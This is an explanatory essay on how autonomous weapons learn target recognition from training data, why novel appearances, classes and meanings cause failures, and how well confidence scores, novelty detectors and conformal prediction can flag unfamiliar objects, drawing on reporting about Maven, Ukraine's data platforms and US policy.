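# Military targeting and novel situations: the limits of training data and when a weapon should defer to a human

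## How does a weapon learn to recognise targets, and what counts as a novel situation?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Militaries want such weapons largely for places where jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some older ones home on a radar signal or react to the speed and course of an incoming missile. Many newer designs depend on target recognition software, which sorts sensor data into classes such as tank, truck or person. The software learns its decision rule from training data rather than from a written description of each class. These data are labelled examples, typically images in which people have marked the objects, and the software recognises what resembles them. A novel situation is a case that the training data do not represent because its appearance, its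 class or its meaning is new, and such cases keep arising in war.

It is hard to establish how many such weapons are in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points to the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. There is less doubt about the use of automatic target recognition, which CSIS describes as already routine in Ukraine.

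### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical system, camera drones patrol a district behind a front line and record 5,000 objects a day, including cars, tractors, sheds, army lorries and an occasional tank. The software must sort military vehicles from everything else. If it misclassifies one object in a hundred, it makes 50 errors a day. Some are false alarms (a tractor labelled as a military vehicle) and some are misses (a tank labelled as something else), and a single accuracy figure does not show how many there are of each.

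Suppose one of the 5,000 is a tank parked at the edge of a wood. The camera produces a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for brightness and colour. In the next step, detection, the software scans the grid and draws a box around each region that probably holds an object. If an object gets no box, the later steps cannot recover it, however good they are.

A classifier then computes a raw score for each class from the contents of the box. Suppose the tank gets 4 for "military vehicle" and 1 for "everything else". A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the share for "military vehicle" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹), or 54.6 ÷ 57.3, which is about 0.95. The class with the larger share becomes the label, and 0.95 is its confidence score.

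A score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match its actual rates of correct answers. The formula does not guarantee calibration. It uses only the gap between the raw scores, so raw scores of −4 and −7, which an object with little resemblance to either class might produce, also have a gap of 3 and yield 0.95.

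The classifier's output then goes to a rule that people write by hand. In the invented system, the rule might be to engage if the label is "military vehicle", the confidence score is at least 0.90, the object is inside the permitted area and the permitted period has not run out. The tank meets these conditions. With a threshold of 0.99, the weapon would not engage the tank or some of the tractors mislabelled as military vehicles, because a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Once all the conditions hold, the weapon tracks the tank, times its release and steers onto it.

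Training data shape the detection and classification steps. In training, the software processes a labelled image, compares its output with the label, and adjusts its internal weights, which may number many millions, slightly towards the right answer. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The data also influence the hand-written rule indirectly, since developers commonly choose a threshold like 0.90 by looking at scores on labelled images.

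Those images usually come from the same source as the rest. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. A random split is a fair check on whether the model has merely memorised its examples. But if all the pictures date from one summer, a high test score measures performance only in that summer's conditions. A random split therefore cannot reveal distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the system meets in use.

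### Written rules and learned rules

Older automatic weapons use preset rules rather than learning from training data. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, checks whether a radar contact is approaching, is on course to hit the ship, and has a speed within set limits. Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers, lets the crew write if-then rules before a fight, based on a contact's speed, height, bearing and reply to an identification signal. Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, sorts radar tracks into aircraft and kinds of missile by comparing their speed, altitude and trajectory with stored criteria.

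An engineer can read, question and change each of those conditions, and after a wrong engagement an investigator can find the condition that the contact met. A learned decision rule consists of weights, with no readable conditions to inspect, which is what Colijn and Podar mean when they call these systems black boxes. Developers correct it by training it again with new examples. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such American weapons, requires testing to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data.

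Learned recognition exists because written rules run out. Very few things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, so two or three measurements go a long way. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws the contrast from the soldier's side. He led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and in 2009 authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. The sky, he writes, is structured and has little clutter, while a street in a war is full of wrecks, rubble, people moving unpredictably and opponents who are trying to blend in. No one has managed to state in terms of pixels what all tanks have in common when mud, netting, shadow and viewing angle change every pixel. (Written rules also fail on cases that their authors did not foresee. The authors do at least know which quantities the rule looks at.)

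Learning and autonomy are separate properties, though public debate tends to conflate them. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security classes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It did not need to learn what a radar looks like, because it could find one by its transmissions. Conversely, a drone with the latest recognition software may still fire only at targets a human has picked.

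### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive still allows it to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, decide when to fire and home in on them, provided that the operator chooses the targets.

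The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. This matters for learned recognition because a classifier outputs classes. An operator who picks six particular tanks has selected a target group. If the operator instead sends the invented system to strike whatever it labels "military vehicle", the operator has chosen only a class, the classifier selects the targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

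The boundary can also shift during flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The technical problem is at least as awkward. Recognition software can label an object as a tank, but it cannot determine from a picture of a single vehicle whether that tank belonged to the original formation. Unless the drones have tracked each tank throughout, they are now searching for a class of target rather than attacking the specific tanks an operator selected.

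The hardware also doesn't determine the level of autonomy. Just Security reports that the Altius drones of the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission cycle by themselves, and the company markets them with a supervising operator. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which makes their use semi-autonomous even though they could operate autonomously.

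American policy prohibits none of these levels. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by striking materiel, such as missiles, instead of people. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do this work, though the directive does not name them. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a weaker requirement than it seems. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, a human must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The human judgment may therefore come before the novel object appears.

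These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, including shorter testing and less room for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

Decision-support systems fall outside all three categories. They are software that proposes or ranks targets for humans, who decide whether to strike, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. CSIS wants to count software that commands munitions as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That is consistent with the directive, which has always classified systems by who selects the targets. But CSIS also wants to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include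 software that only lists targets. The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is worth keeping, even where the difference is small in practice. The invented system would make the same 50 errors a day whether its labels triggered a weapon or appeared on a screen, but with decision support a person still has the chance to catch them.

### Three kinds of novelty

The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors, but does not divide these situations into types. For learned recognition, it helps to divide them by what is new, because each type makes the engagement go wrong at a different step.

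A familiar object can have a **new appearance**. For example, a system trained only on images of tanks on grass or sand may encounter one covered in snow. It has the right label for the tank, but the pixels differ from those in its training examples. The detector may miss the tank, or the classifier may label it "everything else". Colijn and Podar note that this problem can develop gradually during a war, as the environment changes from the one in which the system learned. More training images can help in principle, but somebody has to collect images of tanks in snow, in smoke, at dusk and under whatever netting the other side adopts next.

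**New class.** The drones meet a type of vehicle that was not in the training data, perhaps a tracked forest-clearing machine with a long boom at the front. The classifier cannot output "none of these". It must assign scores that add up to one across the classes it has, and the boom may look enough like a gun barrel for the machine to be classified as a military vehicle. A newly fielded armoured vehicle can also be misclassified as farm machinery. The "everything else" class may not catch all such cases, because the model learned it from whichever cars, sheds and tractors the developers happened to gather, and they could not gather examples of everything.

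A situation can be novel because a familiar person or object has taken on a new meaning. A soldier may surrender, a barracks may become a school, or an army lorry, labelled as a military vehicle with a justified score of 0.95, may be carrying villagers away from shelling. The weapon may detect and classify all of these correctly and still make a wrongful strike, because its hand-written rule treats the label as enough to establish a lawful target. Distinction, the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, depends on what people are doing and what an object is used for, as well as what it is.

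Here *x* is the image and *y* is the right answer. With a new appearance, the weapon receives values of *x* that were rare or absent in training, while the correct *y* for a tank stays the same. With a new class, the training data contain no examples of the kind of thing that produced *x*. With a new meaning, the correct *y* has changed, though *x* may be ordinary. Colijn and Podar group new uniforms and changed legal definitions together as forms of "model drift", but this scheme separates them, because a new uniform changes *x* while a new definition changes the correct *y* for the same *x*.

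Ramos illustrates the problem of meaning with a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He concludes that the trouble with machines in ground combat is a lack of judgment, which more data and computing power will not supply. This goes too far for the tank under snow, since a winter's worth of pictures might well fix that problem. His argument is stronger for problems of meaning, though these differ too. Surrender often has visible signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, and developers can label pictures of those. But the former barracks may have the same roof and yard in aerial images as before, and the change that matters may be recorded only in the files of a local education office.

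## How much of a war can training data cover?

Of the three kinds of novelty, a new appearance looks the easiest to fix, since the missing images can be collected, for example by photographing tanks in snow. Militaries rarely publish how a recognition system performs before it has been trained on such images. The published figures are mostly American and mostly second-hand, and they do not all measure accuracy in the same way. But the drops in accuracy are so large that this imprecision matters less than it otherwise would.

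### When the conditions changed

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 per cent.

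The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which change caused the errors, and the published account gives no sample size. It was also not a field result, although Air Force Times described it in 2026 as accuracy in "real conditions". It is still unusually useful evidence of distribution shift because it gives both an accuracy figure and a confidence figure. The invented system engages at 0.90 or above, so it would have acted on many of the wrong answers. Simpson blamed the people who chose the examples, saying "we fed it the wrong training data."

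Published benchmarks had shown milder versions of the effect for years. The best-known public collection of radar images of military vehicles, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s. In its usual test, developers train on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks reached about 99 per cent on that test roughly a decade ago, but two degrees is a small change. Scores fall when researchers test at 30 degrees, and fall much further at 45. A subtler problem is that each type of vehicle tended to stand on its own patch of ground, so a network can identify a vehicle partly from the surrounding soil and grass, which no longer works once the vehicle moves elsewhere.

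The longest record comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which supports decisions across the American combatant commands. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, recounts that the first algorithms went to special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later got some use out of them. During one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

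In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times still relied on those figures in 2026. The human figure came from analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. But Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it lacked a baseline for humans. Team members also thought the comparison was unfair, since algorithms could search areas that no human could cover.

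The failures Manson describes by theatre are easier to interpret because she explains what had changed. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert recognised almost nothing in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green, and their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow, and they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

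The same episode is also the best evidence for collecting more data. Manson recalls in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and pressed the companies to retrain their algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover. By May, about three months into the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, Kraus writes, and on its record day it passed 267. New data could therefore close the gap, but a column of tanks on an open road is about as easy to photograph as any target in war, and the pictures did not exist until the war had started. An army that counts on automated targeting in the first days of a war would have to use the old model.

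More recent results are less encouraging. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect imagery of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson nonetheless concluded in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones meant to carry it. On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. Manson also blames late algorithms, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the failure isn't clear evidence that training data has reached its limits. Still, the large collection effort has not yet led to a dependable recogniser for the open sea, a much plainer background than a street.

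Retraining a weapon's model for one theatre may also make it less reliable in others. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider a weapon whose training data span many climates but whose developers test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment improves the model's score in Europe but may worsen its performance in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. Nobody finds out because nobody tests there. They argue for this effect without measuring it, but it follows from developers' practice of fixing the errors they can see.

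### What more footage adds

People who expect the problem to fade usually think more data will reduce it, and Ukraine has collected a great deal. Its defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform built around 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield. Most come directly from DELTA, the military's battle-management software, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that the images come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies* describes another Ukrainian platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, which offers developers data collected in different weather, at different times of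 day and with different types of sensor.

Kyiv began sharing this material widely in 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) covered the announcement in March, and agreements with Germany and Britain followed in April and August. According to Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026), the British defence ministry has since invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs. The companies must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the images, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its troops. Separately, Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on half a million hours of footage from the war.

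Half a million hours of footage at 25 frames a second is 45 billion frames, 9,000 times the size of the Avengers collection. That count overstates how much information the footage contains, because a ten-second clip of one tank gives 250 frames but hardly more information than a single frame. Footage also has to be labelled before it can be used as training data. The Maven team first tried volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent, and they sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Older footage, stored in cupboards for years, turned out to be unusable with the current systems.

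The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Avengers detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment that appears in DELTA's video streams. Antoniuk gives the figure as about 70 per cent of enemy targets, which is a bigger claim because many targets never appear on video. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The ministry's figure and Matviyuk's can both be right. To calculate the ministry's percentage, somebody must already know what equipment a video shows, so a vehicle that neither the software nor a human noticed isn't counted. The percentage also doesn't measure false detections, such as tractors labelled as tanks.

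Footage on this scale helps most with new appearances. A model trained on images of tanks at dusk, in mud and in infrared will encounter fewer views that are new to it. The footage helps with a new class of object only after the first examples have reached the front and been filmed and labelled. The deliberate delay adds to that wait for Ukraine's partners. The footage helps least with meaning, since labels such as "infantry" seldom record what the people in the frame were about to do.

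The footage also covers only the war in Ukraine, so it includes few images of targets such as Chinese destroyers. The first technology from the British partnership is expected to guard a defence site in Britain against protesters and hostile intelligence-gathering. If it relies on the battlefield images, a model trained on images of people at the front in Ukraine will have to classify people outside a fence in Britain, a fairly drastic change from its training data.

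### Synthetic images and pretrained models

Defense One notes that makers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but a military can't easily do that with Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Developers therefore generate artificial pictures and video from the real ones they have. With an accurate computer model of a missile launcher, they can show it from above, from the side, at dusk or under snow, the kind of variety that the program in Simpson's test lacked.

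Developers can use artificial images to combine things they already know about, but not to supply a vehicle they have never heard of, and a network may come to rely on quirks of those images that no real camera produces. A report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, goes further. As described in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, it argues that real battlefields will always produce more varied data than the sample on which developers build and check a system. The article gives the example of a company's 2020 demonstration of an algorithm that could separate military from civilian vehicles. The video showed a person in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets. Once a test has exposed that sort of mistake, soldiers can watch for it and developers can add pictures of trees. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote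 the UNIDIR report, worries more about failures that no test has exposed, since nobody has a reason to look for them.

Large pretrained vision models also add breadth. Developers train them on enormous general image collections, then adapt them to a task with a smaller set of labelled examples. In 2021, OpenAI released an early one, CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It lost much less accuracy than conventional models when familiar objects appeared as sketches or in odd settings, but it was weak at classifying satellite images. Developers have since addressed that weakness by training models on satellite images too. In 2025, Meta released a version of DINOv3 trained on hundreds of millions of them.

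For the tank under snow this should help a good deal, because a model that has seen snow on cars, sheds and buses needs fewer pictures of snow on tanks. It may also help with new classes, since a model trained on captions can match an unfamiliar vehicle to a description such as "forestry machine". But the internet has far fewer pictures of a weapon an enemy has just unveiled than of forestry machines. Broad training can also cause errors. Popular Science mentions an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that had learned to read from its training captions, classified the apple as an iPod. As for meaning, a general model may recognise a playground or a white flag without special training, but it still has only the picture to go on.

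### Counting what is missing

A developer can estimate how much a collection leaves out without knowing what is missing. Suppose people have labelled 100,000 scenes for the invented system and sorted them into types, such as "lorry under trees at dusk", and 400 of those types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of types seen once by the total number of scenes. The result, 400 ÷ 100,000 or 0.4 per cent, estimates the chance that the next scene will be of a type the collection lacks. If each of the day's 5,000 objects counts as one scene, about 20 will be of unseen types.

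The scenes in a collection can be used to estimate how often a new scene will be of a type the collection lacks. If one scene is pulled out at random, its type will be missing from the other 99,999 only if that scene was the sole example, which is true of 400 scenes in 100,000. A new scene from the front is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its type is missing is also about 400 in 100,000. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a scene belongs to type *i*, and *N* the number of scenes collected. The expected share of encounters with unseen types is the sum over all types of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of *N pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second by *N* gives almost exactly the first.

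The 20 encounters will not all produce errors, because the software will label some unseen types correctly. Whether it can flag them as unfamiliar is a separate problem. The estimate also depends on how developers define types and count scenes. Finer types, such as "light snow" and "heavy snow" instead of "snow", produce more singletons and a higher estimate. Counting every video frame as a scene can make the estimate too low. If a type occurs in only one ten-second clip, it appears 250 times instead of once, so it no longer counts as a singleton and the data looks more complete than it is.

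More data lowers the estimate, but often slowly. Suppose the developers double the collection to 200,000 scenes. Some of the old singletons turn up again, but new rare types appear for the first time, and the number of singletons rises to 600. The estimate is now 0.3 per cent, or 15 encounters a day. Doubling the collection has cut the estimate by a quarter, and the types still missing are rarer and harder to find.

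Testing has a similar limit. If the finished system makes no errors in 3,000 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 error-free tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of error-free tests. For the invented system, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means 5 errors a day. To show that it makes fewer than one a day, testers would need 15,000 tests without an error.

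The tests also have to be independent, but weapons tests often are not. If the 3,000 images come from 30 flights, each over the same few vehicles in the same weather, the number of independent tests may be closer to 30 than to 3,000. The limit on the error rate would then be about 10 per cent, or 500 errors a day.

Together, the two calculations show why a perfect score is weak evidence about novel situations. If unseen types make up 0.4 per cent of the test scenes, 3,000 tests include only about 12 of them. Twelve correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent on such scenes. Testers would have to deliberately seek out rare cases, which requires some idea of what they are. A National Academies study for the US Air Force concluded that how many tests are enough depends as much on the end user as on the developers and testers, and that users will compare the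 system with how they managed before it. For example, a unit that used to make 50 errors a day may find five tolerable.

### An enemy who adapts

Both calculations assume that future scenes will come from the same mix as past ones. Seasons strain that assumption, and so does the gradual drift that Colijn and Podar describe, in which a war changes its surroundings. An enemy who learns which appearances the software misses will deliberately use them more often, so rare cases will stop being rare. If a type that made up one scene in 100,000 becomes one in ten, the invented system will meet it 500 times a day, a change that neither the estimate of 20 nor the limit of 5 accounts for.

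Disguises and decoys have long fooled people, but human observers differ in what they notice. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a disguise or decoy that misleads one drone will tend to mislead all the others running the same software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argued in April 2026 that predictable behaviour becomes a weakness when an opponent has the resources of a state intelligence service. The group also warns that an enemy might tamper with the training data and so introduce errors before the weapon is ever used.

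Ukraine constantly adds new images to its collection for retraining, but how well retraining works depends on the speed of updates at least as much as on the size of the collection. Suppose an enemy changes the look of its vehicles every 30 days, and it takes 15 days to film the new look, label the images, retrain the model and load it onto the drones. The model is then out of date half the time, whether the collection holds 5 million frames or 5 billion. The 70 per cent that Ukraine reports is therefore better read as performance against a particular enemy's current habits than as a fixed property of the software.

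Adapting also limits what the enemy can do, since a tank under netting in a wood is not advancing. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Fixed installations cannot easily change their appearance. So training data may cover an army quite well while it attacks in the open, but poorly a month later, once it has dug in.

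### Data or judgement?

People disagree about how much of the remaining gap more data would close. Ramos, the former Ranger officer, says that the problem in close ground combat is judgement. He names Eric Schmidt, once chief executive of Google, among those who treat such gaps as temporary and expect data and computing power to close them. One member of the Maven team was more optimistic still, telling Manson that "The machine can't be worse than a human". Bloomberg's figures of 60 and 84 per cent contradict that claim for the version they describe, though they are now old.

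The record on appearance favours Schmidt's side, because the algorithms in Ukraine recovered once they had the right pictures. The difficulties are time, cost and an enemy who keeps moving.

More pictures of the same kind would not solve Ramos's case of the child crouched by a roadside. Suppose a camera records 1,000 such children in poses that look identical. In 990 cases the child is playing, hiding or hurt, and in 10 the child is planting a bomb. The most accurate rule a system could learn from these pictures labels every child harmless and misses the 10. A million more pictures would measure that 1 per cent error rate more precisely but not reduce it, because pictures that look the same have different correct labels. To separate the cases, a system would need other information, such as video of the preceding ten minutes or a phone call to someone in the village.

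People often use "more data" to mean both more examples of the same kind and information of another kind. Schmidt's side can reasonably claim the second as an advantage too, since machines can combine many sources quickly. Ramos partly concedes this. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome of his own mistake in 2009. His case against the machine is weaker when the deciding fact exists somewhere but nobody has connected it to the target.

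The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to have been such a case. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall was built between them, between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thinks the missile flew to the coordinates it had. Better recognition of buildings would probably not have helped. But the school had a website, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. The information that mattered was available in writing, and finding it would have required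 only a process that made a person or software check.

Judgement, in Ramos's sense, starts where people cannot supply a reliable right answer for the software to learn. Labellers can agree that a picture shows a tank, but they will agree much less often that a man on a roof with a phone is directing fire, and the picture may never be enough to decide. Where experts disagree about a label, a model can learn to imitate one of them or to average their answers, but adding more examples does not make either result correct.

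Investigations after strikes would be the best source of such labels, because they can establish who the people were and what they were doing. They are slow and expensive, and in 2026 the Pentagon was doing less of this work. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the defense secretary cut the workforce of the military's centre for civilian protection by about 90 per cent and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

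## Can a targeting system tell that a situation is new?

If about 20 of the 5,000 objects the invented system processes in a day belong to types missing from its training data, it matters whether the software can flag them before the weapon acts. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) treats the ability to indicate low confidence as a basic requirement for such systems. But a confidence score can be high for an object unlike anything in the training data, so a system that relies on the score may give no warning.

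### Why an unknown object can score highly

Suppose the classifier has three classes, tank, tractor and lorry, and gives the forest-clearing machine with the long boom raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax share for tank is then

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 = 0.936,

which leaves 0.047 for tractor and 0.017 for lorry. At best, 0.936 is the probability that the machine is a tank, given that it is one of the three, and it is none of them.

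The network can give an unknown object a high share for one class rather than three similar shares, because training only adjusts the weights to separate tanks from tractors and lorries, and a long tube at the front does that well. If the boom is twice as long as any gun barrel, the network may respond twice as strongly. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the share for tank to 0.997, even though the longer boom makes the object less like a tank.

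Developers can correct some overconfidence. They group test answers by confidence score and count how many in each group are right. Of 1,000 answers with scores near 0.90, about 900 should be right. If the count is much lower, developers can divide all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the machine's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence score for tank falls to 0.74. The label stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the scores.

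This improves calibration on images like those the developers used to choose the constant. It does not guarantee good calibration on images from a different sensor, like the one that caused the Air Force program General Simpson described to fail. Calibration is also an average, so rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose a model gives each of 5,000 objects a score of 0.95, and is right about 95 per cent of the 4,980 familiar ones and none of the 20 new ones. It is still right 94.6 per cent of the time overall, so a calibration check would find almost nothing wrong.

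### Thresholds, distances and disagreement

The simplest form of novelty detection flags any object whose highest share falls below a threshold. This catches unknown objects that get middling scores, but not the forest machine. Some methods use the highest raw score instead, because the softmax keeps only the gaps between scores, which hides a weak match to every class.

Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen new image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. *SphOR* (2025) compares methods on ordinary photographs. The best score about 99 per cent on house numbers, where some digits are known and others are not, but only about 84 per cent on a harder collection of everyday objects. At 84 per cent, the detector gives the familiar image the higher score in about one pair in six.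 Methods have still improved considerably since 2016, when OpenMax was introduced, which scores 58 per cent on the same collection.

Another approach measures how far a new image is from the training data inside the network. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied a well-known version, deep nearest neighbours, to military radar images. They scaled each list, as a vector, to the same length, found the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99 per cent of those distances fell below. Software flags a new image if its distance to the nearest reference image is above the threshold. However, the network may have kept only the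 features that helped separate its known classes. If it responds mainly to the long tube, the forest machine's list may be too close to those of tanks to be flagged.

A developer can also train several models from different random starting weights and check whether they disagree. If three models give the forest machine tank shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.50, the average is about 0.50, well below the invented system's threshold of 0.90. Rainey and colleagues did not test disagreement as an alarm, but their results suggest why it might work. They trained 50 networks of the same design on the same data. On fresh images close to the training data, accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 per cent. On real radar images taken from a much steeper angle, it ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent, so the best and worst networks must have disagreed about most of them. But all the models share any gaps in the data. If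 every model has learned that a long tube means a tank, they will agree on the wrong answer. Running several models on a small drone also takes several times the computing power of running one.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose developers set aside 999 labelled images that the model has not trained on. For each, they calculate one minus the share the model gave to the correct label, so a large number means a poor answer. They sort these numbers and take the 950th smallest, say 0.90. For each new image, the software lists every label with a share of at least 0.10. A clear view of a tank yields the set "tank", while a vehicle in shadow with shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 yields two labels. A cautious design could let the weapon engage only when the set contains a single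 label.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the set will contain the right label at least 95 per cent of the time. This is because the image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 950 of them its correct label is included in the set. The argument works for any model, but a bad model produces large sets.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new image with any of the 999 wouldn't change the odds. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all images. With 5,000 objects a day, it allows 250 wrong sets, and the 20 new objects could all be among them. If an object belongs to an unknown class, its set is certain to be wrong because the system doesn't have the right label to include.

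Developers can apply the same ranking to a novelty score, such as the distance to the nearest training image. This caps the share of familiar cases that the detector flags by mistake at, say, 5 per cent. It does not measure the share of new cases that the detector catches, because the calculation uses only familiar cases.

### Radar and aerial images

Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained their networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of vehicle. They added heavy random noise to the simulated images to help the networks cope with real radar images. They then examined four of the networks closely, setting the distance threshold to flag 1 per cent of the reference images.

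| Test images | Flagged as new | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, familiar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no right label exists |
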